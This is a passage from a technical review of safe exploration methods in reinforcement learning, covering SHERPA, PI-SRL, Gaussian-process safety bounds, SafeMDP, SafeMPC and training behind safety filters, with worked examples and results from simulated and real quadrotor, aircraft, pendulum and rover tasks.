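| Quadrotor, proximity metric | 44% | 161 | 34 |
| Aircraft, random actions | – | 60 | – |
| Aircraft, operative metric | 15.7% | 154 | 58 |
| Aircraft, proximity metric | 22% | 350 | 129 |

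Both metrics greatly outperformed random actions, but neither was reliable on the aircraft. The proximity metric did better there, while the operative metric was much better in the room.

The operative metric depends on good and bad commands having different predicted outcomes. In the quadrotor task they do, because a command lasts 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and a quarter turn takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, so turning away from a wall clearly leads to different tiles from flying straight on. The aircraft's longest command lasts only half a second. In that time, the strongest elevator command changes the altitude by 0.15 ft, which is about a fortieth of a tile's height and far less than the graph's rounding. The operative metric therefore gives almost no indication of which command will stop a descent.

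A typical failure began with a gentle descent that the controller did not correct, because the tiles just ahead were still safe. As the aircraft approached the lower limit, the five-step commands became unsafe first, then the shorter ones. After about 13.5 seconds, no safe command remained, so the controller acted at random, and the aircraft soon went below the limit. Random actions are a poor last resort here because the aircraft needs more than a second of consistent control to level off. The warning comes on 30 ft before the limit, which is enough room to recover from a 4° descent only if the controller starts promptly and holds the elevator nose-up.

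The proximity metric has an advantage here because it also compares pitch angle and pitch rate with those of visited states, and these change within half a second even though the altitude does not. By keeping them close to familiar values, the controller prevents the flight path from becoming steep. But the path also has to change direction from time to time, because a steady slope of only 1° uses up 80 ft in about 15 seconds. A constant slope could be no more than about a quarter of a degree if the aircraft were to last the full minute. In one successful run, the controller alternated between level flight and slight climbs and descents, always within 1° of level. The aircraft was safe, but it explored only a small part of the permitted range.

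In the quadrotor task, the same preference for familiar states often caused crashes. If the quadrotor did not begin with a turn, the controller pitched it backwards to slow it down, let it drift until it was close to a wall, and then pitched it backwards again. The quadrotor hit the wall if it was moving too fast. Otherwise, it reversed, drifted towards the opposite side and repeated the manoeuvre for the rest of the run.

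Quadrotors that began with a turn were safer but explored even less. At 0.5 m/s and a turning rate of 45 to 60 degrees per second, a quadrotor flies in a circle with a radius of about half a metre, which encloses roughly 1% of the floor. The table counts such a run as a full success, although the quadrotor learns almost nothing new after the first lap. Quadrotors using the operative metric completed every run and also explored the room.

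### Combining the metrics

Nunes repeated the experiments and added a combined metric, ProxOp, which uses the proximity metric while the warning is off and the operative metric while it is on. The reverse arrangement did worse in testing. Nunes also considered averaging the actions selected using each metric, with fixed weights, but ProxOp switches between the metrics instead.

The study also tried a different shape for the predicted set. Interval models produce boxes. Nunes replaced them with ellipsoids, following a method by Koller and colleagues. An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q consists of all states x for which

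(x − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − p) ≤ 1

If the state changes by a linear rule, from x to Ax + b, the ellipsoid becomes another ellipsoid with centre Ap + b and shape matrix AQAᵀ, so it is easy to update at each step. The method also estimates the model's error from data, starting with a few samples from a safe part of the state space, so the designer does not have to specify the bounds beforehand. The method requires continuous coordinates, so Nunes could not use it on the quadrotor model, whose pitch has only three settings.

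Each success rate in the table comes from 100 runs. The last two columns give the computing time per step in the aircraft task, on a laptop processor.

| Metric in Nunes's tests | Quadrotor, intervals | Aircraft, intervals | Aircraft, ellipsoids | Time per step, intervals | Time per step, ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operative | 99% | 54% | 11% | 0.334 s | 0.493 s |
| Proximity | 7% | 90% | 85% | 0.00066 s | 0.0095 s |
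| ProxOp | 28% | 88% | 81% | 0.736 s | 0.486 s |

The two metrics changed places again, which supports the explanation based on the aircraft's slow response. But the success rates are very different from those in the 2016 paper. The proximity metric's success rate rose from 22% to 90% on the aircraft and fell from 44% to 7% on the quadrotor. With 100 runs, chance alone cannot explain such gaps, and the published settings for the quadrotor are the same in both studies, so implementation details must matter a great deal. One difference is that a tile marked as possibly fatal keeps that label in Nunes's version, whereas the rule in the 2016 paper lets a later all-clear reading change it to safe. Nobody has shown how much of the gap this explains.

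Nunes recommends ProxOp when a designer does not know which metric will suit the task, because it beat the worse of the other two metrics in both tasks. The interval results do not support that advice. The operative metric had a higher success rate than ProxOp when each was measured on its worse task (54% against 28%) and a higher average over the two tasks (76.5% against 58%). It would therefore have been the better blind choice. The case for ProxOp is stronger with ellipsoids, where it completed 81% of the aircraft runs and the operative metric completed 11%. A designer with a simulator can test each metric on the task and pick the best one.

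ProxOp's weak result on the quadrotor suggests that switching to the operative metric at the warning is often too late. By then, choosing actions by the proximity metric may already have put the quadrotor in a corner or let it pick up too much speed. If the operative metric were used alone, it would guide the choice of actions from the start.

Ellipsoids lowered every success rate, though the drop for the proximity metric and ProxOp was small enough to be due to chance. This may be partly because the method first describes the model's error as a box and then encloses the box in an ellipsoid, which adds extra margin. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid with the same proportions as the box must be twice as wide in every coordinate to enclose it, and has about five times the volume. The operative metric is affected most because it depends on which tiles the ellipsoid touches, and Nunes's version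 overestimates this set. In the simulations, an aircraft using this metric often could not recover from a climb or descent. The proximity metric uses only the ellipsoid's centre and greatest weighted width.

### Deciding before the next step

In the aircraft task, the controller must choose an action within each 0.1 s control step. The operative metric takes 0.334 s, more than three times the step, and ProxOp takes more than seven times the step. The proximity metric takes 0.00066 s, about 1/150 of the step, and even with ellipsoids it takes less than a tenth of the step. Nunes concludes that the operative metric and ProxOp cannot run in real time in their current form, especially on a drone with limited computing power.

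The control step in the quadrotor task is 0.5 s. If the computing times were the same for this task, computing the operative metric on the laptop would just fit within one step, but ProxOp would still be too slow.

The program spends most of its time updating tile values, because it checks every tile within sensor range at every step. The metric is simple to calculate, so a better program could probably be much faster. In the aircraft task, for example, the warning concerns only altitude and angle of attack. A program could keep one danger label for each of the 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of those two coordinates, along with a list of visited tiles, instead of updating labels across a grid of 390,625 tiles. That would remove the delay, but the operative metric would still have trouble with the aircraft's slow response.

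## Inferring risk from similar states

SHERPA's closeness condition relies on the idea that a state near a visited one is probably survivable too, but SHERPA also needs a model with known error bounds. Other methods start from the same idea and estimate danger from data, and the simplest need no model of the system's dynamics.

### Staying near stored cases

PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), the algorithm by García and Fernández, starts from a baseline controller that performs a task safely but not very well. The agent first learns to imitate this controller by building up a memory of cases. Each case consists of a state, an action for that state and an estimate of the return that follows. When the agent reaches a new state s, it finds the nearest stored state and sets the risk to

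ρ(s) = 0 if the distance to the nearest case is less than θ, otherwise 1

If the risk is 0, the state counts as known and the agent repeats the stored action. If the risk is 1, the baseline controller acts and the agent stores that action as a new case. The threshold θ is the average distance between consecutive states when the baseline controller is running, so a known state lies within about one average step of a stored state.

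Safety depends on which cases the agent stores. When García and Fernández recorded everything the baseline controller did in 100 helicopter flights, they collected 600,000 cases, but the resulting policy kept crashing. With the threshold rule, fewer than 50,000 cases were enough to fly safely, probably because the agent is partly in control while it collects them, so its memory includes corrections for its own mistakes.

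Once it can imitate the baseline, the agent starts to explore. In known states it adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action. If this takes it into an unknown state, the baseline controller takes over until the agent is back in known territory. After an episode whose total reward is close to the best so far, the agent adds the unknown states it visited to its memory. It also replaces a stored action with the noisy one if

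r + γV(s′) − V(s) > 0

where V is the stored estimate of the return. This means that the noisy action turned out better than expected. When the memory is full, the agent deletes the cases it uses least.

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks:

| Task | State variables | Threshold θ | Maximum number of cases | Noise σ with the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 3 | 0.01 | 207 | 0.09 |
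| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0.02 | 12,572 | 0.00009 |
| Hovering a helicopter | 12 | 0.3 | 49,735 | 0.009 |
| Managing a company | 12 | 100 | 513 | 90 |

More noise improved the policies up to a point but also caused more accidents. In the parking task, the car never hit anything with σ at 0.0009, but it hardly improved on the baseline. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle and averaged 6.1 points per trial, against 4.75 for the baseline, but it collided in about 79 of 500 trials. In the helicopter task, by contrast, σ at 0.0009 was enough to cut the average loss per flight from about 85,000 points under pure imitation to about 36,000, with no crashes in 5,000 flights. Raising σ to 0.009 cut the loss to about 15,000 but caused some crashes. The evolutionary method that won the 2009 helicopter competition lost about 14,000 and crashed far more often.

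The best noise level in the table varies by a factor of a million from task to task, partly because the actions have different units. García and Fernández recommend starting with a noise level σ of 0.0000009 and raising it until the policy is good enough or there is too much damage. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real machine this method finds the limit on σ only by causing too much damage.

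PI-SRL also detects that a state is unknown only when the agent is already in it, and by then the state may be lead-to-fatal. García and Fernández assume only that the baseline controller makes an accident less likely from there. They acknowledge that the agent will often have an accident while exploring if the known area borders directly on a fatal one. Setting σ to zero does not guarantee safety either when conditions change. After they tripled the random disturbance to the steering, the parking agent kept hitting the wall even though it added no noise of its own.

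*Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (Serrano, Morales and Hernandez-Leal, 2019) presents RMS, an algorithm for problems with discrete states that measures similarity to known dangers instead of known safe states. RMS compares each newly discovered state with the risky states the agent already knows and infers a risk from the resemblance. It then adjusts the reward, a technique called reward shaping, to steer the ordinary learning algorithm that chooses the actions away from states that look risky.

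PI-SRL therefore counts a state unlike anything in memory as risky, whereas RMS gives no warning about such a state because it resembles no known danger. RMS needs examples of known dangers before it can identify others, as do learned safety critics, which predict the chance of an accident from experience. Like a large penalty, the RMS signal discourages dangerous actions but does not rule them out.

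### Estimating risk over several steps

Similar states are not always equally safe, since one step can separate firm ground from a cliff. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) make this objection to PI-SRL in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* and propose an agent that learns the effects of each action separately in each state. The agent can see which states within a fixed number of steps are unsafe, which is more information than SHERPA's warning signal provides.

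For each state and action, the agent keeps a count for every possible next state. The designer sets the initial counts, which express a prior belief, and each observed transition adds 1 to the matching count. The estimated probability p̄ of a transition is its count divided by the total for that state and action. From these estimates, the agent calculates the risk R over the next m steps:

R₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0

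Rₙ₊₁(s, a) = Σ p̄(s′ | s, a) Rₙ(s′)

Rₙ(s) = min over a of Rₙ(s, a)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and an unsafe state has a risk of 1 at every stage. After m rounds, R is the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps if the agent takes action a now and the safest known actions afterwards.

Suppose walking forward on an icy path leads to square A with probability 0.9 and to square B with probability 0.1. Both squares are safe, so the one-step risk is zero. But even the best next action has a 1% chance of causing a fall from A and a 30% chance from B. The two-step risk of walking forward is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 3.9%. A longer horizon captures some of the danger in states that are not themselves unsafe.

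An estimate based on few observations may be badly wrong, so Mitta and colleagues also approximate the variance V of the agent's belief about the risk. They then apply Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount, to get an upper limit

Φ = R + √(VC/(1 − C))

The agent can be confident at level C that the true risk is below Φ. For example, if the one-step risk is 5% and the total count is 100, the standard deviation is about 2.2% and Φ at 90% confidence is 11.5%. With a total count of 1,000, Φ would be 7.1%. The agent may choose any action whose Φ is within a permitted maximum. If there is none, it must take an action with the lowest R. The required confidence C falls as the agent visits a state more often, so it gradually takes more risk there.

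The first test was a slippery bridge on a 20 by 20 grid. Each move had a 4% chance of going in a different, random direction. The table gives averages over ten runs with five possible actions. The two rows marked with an asterisk cover 1,500 episodes per run, and the other rows cover 500.

| Initial belief about the moves | Permitted risk | Episodes that reached the goal | Episodes that ended in an unsafe state |
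|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 33% | 81% | 10.8% |
| No information* | 1% | 34% | 27.9% |
| Weak information | 33% | 85% | 6.4% |
| Weak information | 1% | 77% | 0.1% |
| Accurate and confident | 1% | 81% | 2.9% |
| Accurate and confident | 0.33% | 84% | 0.2% |
| Q-learning with a penalty* | – | 28% | 66.0% |

At a permitted risk of 1%, the agent with accurate beliefs had more accidents than the one with weak information. It correctly put the chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction at 1%, so it would walk right next to an unsafe square. The other agent put the chance at 6.25% and usually kept one square further away. A pessimistic belief can therefore protect an agent better than a correct one if the designer sets the permitted risk too high.

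The opposite problem arose when the agent had no information and a strict limit. Every action near danger seemed too risky, so the agent picked one at random and, if nothing bad happened, repeated it whenever it returned to that state. One agent chose to stay where it was, and kept doing so until it slipped off the square.

In a second test, a version of the game *Pacman*, the agent lost 77 of 311 games when it looked two steps ahead and 68 of 275 when it looked three steps ahead. Q-learning lost all 1,500 of its games. Mitta and colleagues think the longer horizon probably helped, but the evidence is weak. Training stopped once the agent had won more than 75% of its games, so both loss rates were bound to be close to 25%, and each horizon was tested in only one run.

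Mitta and colleagues also prove that the risk estimate converges to the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state and tries every action there infinitely often. A cautious agent is supposed to avoid some of these states and actions, so its risk estimates for them continue to depend on the designer's initial counts.

### How smoothness gives a confidence bound

Separate counts for every state are impractical when the state is continuous, because the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. It has to generalise from nearby measurements, and a Gaussian process gives a way to calculate how far it can do so. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the unknown values at any group of points as jointly normal, and a function called the kernel specifies how strongly the values at two points are related. A common kernel is

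k(d) = s² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the points, s is the standard deviation before any measurement and ℓ is the length scale. A large ℓ means that the function changes slowly. If the average before any measurement is zero, then one measurement y with noise variance σ² gives the following estimate at distance d:

mean = k(d)y/(s² + σ²)

variance = s² − k(d)²/(s² + σ²)

Suppose a drone must stay where its radio signal is above a limit. The unknown quantity is the margin above that limit, in decibels (dB). The designer sets s to 10 dB, ℓ to 10 m and the standard deviation of the noise to 1 dB. At its starting point, the drone measures a margin of 20 dB. The table shows what it can infer about other places, with the mean minus two standard deviations in the last column.

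| Distance from the measurement | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 19.8 dB | 1.0 dB | 17.8 dB |
| 5 m | 17.5 dB | 4.8 dB | 7.9 dB |
| 8 m | 14.4 dB | 6.9 dB | 0.6 dB |
| 10 m | 12.0 dB | 8.0 dB | −3.9 dB |
| 30 m | 0.2 dB | 10.0 dB | −19.8 dB |

The drone may fly up to 8 m away, where the lower bound is still positive. If it measures 15 dB there, the two readings together clear the way to about 13.6 m. Each safe measurement can extend the safe area a little further. With several measurements, the formulas become

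mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = s² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where the vector y contains the measurements, k contains the kernel values between the new point and each measured point, K contains those between the measured points themselves, and I is the identity matrix.

An interval of two standard deviations on either side of the mean contains a single normal variable about 95% of the time. A guarantee that holds for every state at all times requires a wider interval and an assumption about the true function. The usual assumption is a bound B on the function's norm, which measures its complexity relative to the kernel. A function that changes abruptly has a large norm or no finite norm.

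### Exploring a map

SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, applies these bounds to an agent that knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. A state is safe if some measurable quantity r is at or above a threshold h there. The designer also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, the most that r can change per unit of distance. If l(s′) is the lower confidence bound at a state s′ in the current safe set, then another state s also counts as safe if

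l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

In the drone example, if L is 2 dB per metre, the lower bound of 17.8 dB at the starting point means that every place within 8.9 m is safe.

The agent may enter a newly cleared state only if it can reach that state in one move from the existing safe set and return through cleared states. SafeMDP then identifies states where a favorable measurement could enlarge the safe set. It selects the one with the widest confidence interval, sends the agent there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the bounds.

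The guarantee covers both safety and exploration. If r respects L and the norm bound B, and the measurement noise is bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of measurements, it will also have found every state it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. For this, the confidence interval must extend √β standard deviations on each side of the mean, where after t measurements

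β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

Here γ is the most information that t measurements could provide about r. Even if B and γ are both 1 and δ is 5%, √β is about 211 after ten measurements. With an interval that wide, the drone could not use the reading it took at its starting point to confirm that even that point was safe.

The test on Martian terrain therefore used a constant β of 2, which gives an interval of about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. At that setting, a state that only just passes has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, even if the model is exactly right. The test also judged the safety of moves directly from the intervals, without L. Its success shows that a much less cautious version of the method can work on that terrain, but the theorem does not cover it.

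It also helped that the slope threshold was 25 degrees, although the rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. The researchers had to tune settings such as the length scale, which was 14.5 m, to get both safety and useful exploration. SafeMDP attempted no unsafe move in 525 iterations. A rover that had to be able to return but ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move, and so did a rover that moved at random.

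### Learning how the system moves

For a flying or balancing machine, the designer often knows which states are forbidden but not exactly how the machine responds to its controls. The next state is then

xₜ₊₁ = h(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ)

where h is a known approximate model, g is its unknown error and u is the control. A Gaussian process can learn g from the machine's own movements.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses inference from similar states to keep a system stable. Under a given policy, an equilibrium has a region of attraction, a set of states from which the system returns to the equilibrium without leaving the set. The paper finds such a region using a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. If every step from a state where v ≤ c lowers v, the set of those states is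 a region of attraction, much as a ball that always rolls downhill cannot leave a bowl.

A computer can check this condition only at the points of a grid. Let u(x) be the upper confidence bound on the value of v after one step from x. At every grid point in the region, the requirement is

u(x) < v(x) − L′τ, where L′ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the Lyapunov function, the dynamics and the policy. If all three are 1 and τ is 0.01, each step must lower v by more than 0.03. If L_f is instead 5 and L_π is 10, the required drop rises to 0.56. Bringing it back to 0.03 would require a grid about 19 times finer in each direction, which for two state variables means about 350 times as many points.

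The agent starts with a policy that is stable in a small region. It takes measurements where it is most uncertain, but only where the outcome is sure to stay in the region. It then updates the model, improves the policy and tries to enlarge the region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no measurement takes the system out of the true region. An idealised version also explores at least as much as a comparison method that knows the effects of actions to a set accuracy. Berkenkamp and colleagues' practical algorithm lacks this exploration guarantee because the ideal policy update is intractable.

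Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to right it once it had tilted too far. The initial model gave the pendulum too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger, a neural network was controlling the pendulum better than the initial policy had, and the pendulum had never fallen. The theoretical intervals were again too cautious to be practical, so they used two standard deviations instead, which limits the risk at each state separately rather than over all states together.

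SafeMPC, introduced in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), is closer to SHERPA. The agent must have a return trajectory before each action. This trajectory must lead to a safe region chosen in advance, where a given controller can keep the system indefinitely, whereas a SHERPA backup ends near any visited state or an equilibrium. As in SHERPA, the agent can fall back on the last trajectory if it can't find a new one. For a self-driving car, the safe region could be the centre of the lane at low speed, with a simple steering controller to keep the car there.

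The guarantee applies to the whole period of operation:

Pr[all constraints hold at every time step] ≥ 1 − δ

This is much stronger than a limit on the risk per step, since such risks add up over a long run.

To obtain this guarantee, SafeMPC has to predict a set of states several steps ahead. It does so with ellipsoids, the shape that Nunes later tried in place of interval boxes. At each step, the error in one coordinate is at most

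βσ + ½L_h l² + L_g l

where σ is now the standard deviation of the Gaussian process's prediction, l is the greatest distance from the centre of the current set to its edge, L_h limits how fast the slope of the known model changes, and L_g limits how fast the unknown error changes. Suppose βσ is 0.02, l is 0.1, L_h is 1 and L_g is 0.5. The total is then 0.075, and two-thirds of it comes from the last term. The width of the prediction can therefore depend more on the assumed smoothness than on the data.

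Koller and colleagues used SafeMPC to safely explore the dynamics of a simulated pendulum. They noted that a suitable safe region and controller are generally hard to find. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) relaxed this requirement by letting the system leave the safe region under the backup controller, as long as it never breaks a constraint. It also added a second trajectory, which begins with the same action but pursues the task instead of returning. In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the return trajectory was important for avoiding crashes and the second for completing the task.

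All of these methods assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true of a drone in gusty wind. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) addresses systems in which chance affects the outcome. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) is about using a finite number of samples to predict which states a system can reach.

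Some evidence for related methods comes from real hardware. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention that engineers used a Gaussian-process method to safely improve the controller settings of a real quadrotor. That method treats each complete trial as a single measurement, so it needs a reset after every trial, and the resulting controller suits only one task. Akametalu and colleagues flew a quadrotor with a reachability method that also used a Gaussian process, in this case to estimate the disturbance.

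### When the smoothness constant is wrong

The probability in each of these guarantees applies only if the assumed smoothness is correct. Suppose the drone's designer sets the length scale to 10 m, but walls make the true length scale about 3 m. Under the designer's model, the signal 8 m from the starting point has about a 2% chance of being below the limit. With a length scale of 3 m, the same measurement gives almost no information about the signal there, and the chance is about 48%. The correct model would have let the drone fly only 2.5 m.

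A wrong Lipschitz constant has the same effect. With L set to 2 dB per metre, SafeMDP treats everything within 8.9 m of the starting point as safe. If the signal can fall by 5 dB per metre, it may drop below the limit after 3.6 m. More readings from the starting point would not help, because the error is in how far the method extrapolates from them.

Measurements can show that L is too small. If two accurate readings one metre apart differ by 6 dB, L cannot be 2. But readings that fit the constant do not show that it holds elsewhere, because the agent collects them only in places it has already judged safe. On a flat plain, every measurement would be consistent with a small L until the rover reached a cliff. Estimating the length scale from early data has the same weakness, since a designer normally starts the agent where conditions are calm.

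A very large constant is safer but may prevent exploration altogether. At 10 dB per metre, the drone's first reading establishes safety only within 1.8 m, so on a map with 2 m squares the drone could never leave its starting square. It is better to derive the constant from physics where possible. An engineer can calculate how fast a motor can change a pendulum's speed, for example, but there is no such limit on how suddenly the ground can drop away. For dangers with sharp edges, a sensor that detects the edge from a distance is more reliable than any assumption about smoothness.

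### Safe regions with a gap between them

Even with the right constant, these methods find only the safe states connected to where the agent starts. SafeMDP enlarges its safe set one move at a time, and each new state must have a safe way back. If a band of unsafe ground separates two safe plains, a rover that starts on one plain will never explore the other. The exploration guarantee still holds, because it covers only the states that the agent can safely reach from its starting set. Berkenkamp and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since it enlarges a single region around one equilibrium.

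No safe method can take a rover across unsafe states to reach a safe region beyond them. An engineer tuning a controller, however, can switch directly from one safe setting to another without trying the unsafe ones in between. But a method that infers safety from neighbouring settings has no evidence that the distant setting is safe, so it may miss the best controller.

The parking task is a case of this kind because the routes on either side of the obstacle are both safe, but gradually shifting one towards the other produces routes that hit the obstacle. PI-SRL used random noise to find the better route, and at that noise level it had about 79 collisions in 500 trials. A designer who knows a safe example on the far side can avoid these collisions by including it in the starting set. SafeMDP requires a safe path between any two of its starting states, so a rover facing two plains with no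 safe path between them would need a separate run on each.

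## Training a learner behind a safety filter

A safety filter sometimes overrides the actions an agent proposes during training, which changes what the agent learns. The agent may come to rely on the filter or keep proposing actions that the filter will never allow. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested three ways of preparing a learner for its filter, using small Crazyflie quadrotors, both simulated and real.

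### Which action to record

An agent learns from records of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. When a filter replaces an action, the designer has to choose whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one the machine carried out.

On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that their data come from the current policy, so they need to train on the action the agent proposed, even when the filter executed a different one. The agent then learns as if the filter were part of the environment. Q-learning is off-policy and can learn from actions that something else chose, so it can use either the proposed or the executed action.

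Suppose that in the cliff-walking task, a filter replaces every step off the cliff with a step up, away from the edge. An agent that records the action it proposed, rather than the one the filter substituted, learns that stepping off the cliff has the same effect as stepping up. From an edge square, either action scores only two points less than walking straight on, because the agent has to come back down later. The finished policy still walks along the edge. But if the designer removes the filter, an error of slightly more than two points in the agent's estimates is enough to send it over the cliff, where it loses 100 points.

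Recording only the replacement action can be worse. The agent learns nothing about stepping off the cliff, so its estimate for that action stays at the starting value. If this is zero, as is common, the action looks better than all the others, which lead to losses. The agent proposes it whenever it reaches the edge, and the filter moves the agent up instead. From the square above, going back down looks like the best move, so the agent moves back and forth between the two squares until a random move interrupts it. Recording both the replacement with its real outcome and the proposed action with a penalty avoids this loop.

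In the later experiments of Pollack's thesis, the learner discards every step that SHERPA controlled, because its algorithm is on-policy. This keeps the data consistent, but the agent learns nothing while SHERPA is in control.

### Penalising corrections and choosing safe starts

A designer can also take points away from the agent for each correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a penalty that depends on the size of the correction:

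r′ = r − α‖u − u_safe‖²

Here u is the proposed action, u_safe is the action the filter applied, and α sets the weight of the penalty. With α at 1, the penalty is 0.01 points for a correction of 0.1 and 0.25 points for a correction of 0.5. The usual alternative is a fixed penalty β each time the machine breaks a constraint. The correction penalty comes earlier, since the filter acts before the machine breaks the constraint, and it is larger for a very unsafe proposal than for a slightly unsafe one.

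If the filter is also active during training, the optimal policy never proposes an action that needs correcting, because the proposal would reduce the reward and the filter would not carry it out anyway. Real training doesn't reach the optimal policy, so the agent may still propose unsafe actions.

The penalty is also meant to reduce chattering, in which the agent repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it, making the machine move in jerks. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering by how fast the control inputs changed during a flight.

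Their third change is to check the starting state of each training episode. A randomly chosen state may satisfy every constraint and still be lead-to-fatal, so they run the filter from that state and draw another if the filter cannot find a safe continuation.

### Results with the Crazyflie

These tests used a model predictive safety filter. At each step, it searches for a sequence of inputs that keeps all predicted states within the constraints and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. It chooses a such sequence whose first input is as close as possible to the agent's proposal, and applies only that input. Like SHERPA, it must find a backup plan before every action, but it uses optimisation instead of random search. In the simulation, it planned 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds.

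The simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each version with PPO five times and tested it from 100 starting states. They also tried constrained policy optimization and the safety layer by Dalal and colleagues, two well-known safe learning methods, but neither converged on these tasks.

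Filtering the actions removed nearly all violations during training, especially when combined with safe starts. Safe starts sped up learning and raised the final return. The correction penalty also raised the return and made the flight smoother. All three changes together gave the highest return and the fewest violations in training.

The table compares this combination with ordinary training. The filter was active for every policy in the test flights. The training violations listed for the real drone come from a simulator, because none of the agents learned on the real drone.

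| Test and comparison | Return | Rate of change of the inputs | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, against no penalty | Up to 7.3% higher | Up to 75% lower | 0.22% of steps, against 82.8% |
| Simulation, against the best baseline on each measure | Up to 2.0% higher | Up to 7.8% lower | 0.22% of steps, against 67.0% |
| Real drone, against no penalty | Up to 20% higher | Up to 35% lower | Over 17 times fewer |
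| Real drone, against a violation penalty of 1 | Up to 1.5% higher | 7% higher | 5 times fewer |

A well-chosen violation penalty therefore achieves most of the improvement in the finished policy without a filter during training. On the real drone, the remaining difference in return was small and was measured over five flights per policy. The filter mainly helped by preventing violations during training, which a violation penalty did poorly.

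Agents trained with filtering and safe starts also needed less experience. They reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than agents with ordinary training, and passed a return of 200 (out of a possible 250) with 2.5 times fewer interactions. Each training step with all three changes took five times as long to compute as an ordinary step. But in the slower, more detailed simulator used for the real drone, ordinary steps were only 13% faster.

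The remaining violations matter for learning on real hardware. At 50 steps per second, 0.22% is about one violation every nine seconds. They occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints, which let the filter violate one slightly, with a penalty, when it would otherwise have found no solution. For the real drone, the researchers also set the bound on model error at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations, rather than at the largest measured error of 0.127, because of outliers. The filter's formal guarantee assumes that the bound covers every error, so it did not strictly apply to these flights.

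Every policy broke the constraints when the filter was removed after training, including those that had been penalized for corrections. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not eliminate them. An agent trained behind a filter has little or no experience of the states the filter blocks, and the penalty teaches it only to avoid being corrected. Designers who eventually want to do without the filter would have to treat the unfiltered policy as an untested controller. Agents trained behind the filter scored at least as well with it on as with it off, while agents trained without one scored lower once it was switched on.

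### SHERPA and a curriculum

Unlike the Crazyflie filter, SHERPA does not look for the smallest correction, so the size of its correction indicates little about how dangerous the proposed action was. SHERPA also rejects safe actions when its random search fails, so a penalty on corrections would sometimes penalize the agent for proposing a safe action. Pollack lists feedback from SHERPA to the learner as future work.

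*Safe Curriculum Learning for Optimal Flight Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Pollack and van Kampen, 2020) combines SHERPA with curriculum learning, in which an agent practises on a series of easier tasks before it attempts the real one. For the chain of masses, the agent first controls one mass, then two, then three. It starts each new stage with the control law from the stage before, extended to cover the added mass. If this law already keeps the larger system stable, the agent should need less protection.

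Pollack's thesis tested the idea first with a simpler learner. The table shows how often the chain of three masses crashed. SHERPA had an exact model in these tests, so only the OptiSHERPA results show the effect of model uncertainty.

| Filter in Pollack's first tests | Crashes without a curriculum | Crashes with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 60% of runs | None |
| SHERPA, exact model | 8 of 10 runs | All runs |
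| OptiSHERPA, 1% uncertainty | 60% | None |
| OptiSHERPA, 25% uncertainty | More than 90% | About 30% |

The curriculum alone prevented every crash, but adding SHERPA reintroduced them. Pollack attributes this to SHERPA starting each stage with very few visited states in memory, so that almost no sequence ends close enough to one to count as a backup. SHERPA then overrides a control law that would have kept the masses safe. OptiSHERPA does not require a backup and did no harm when its model was nearly exact. With 25% uncertainty, it too caused crashes that the curriculum alone would have avoided.

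One remedy would be to carry the visited states over from the previous stage. This would weaken the argument for SHERPA's safety, because the agent has never been in those states with the new system and cannot know that they are survivable.

In the later experiments, SHERPA instead predicts how the system will move with the agent's current policy already in control, which can keep the predicted set much narrower. For example, suppose a deviation grows by a factor of between 1.0 and 1.2 per step when nothing counteracts it. After ten steps, it may be anywhere from 1 to 6.2 times its original size. If the policy removes half of the current deviation at every step, the factor falls to between 0.5 and 0.7, and less than 3% of the deviation is left after ten steps, whichever value is correct. The model is equally uncertain in both cases, but the policy reduces the effect of that uncertainty.

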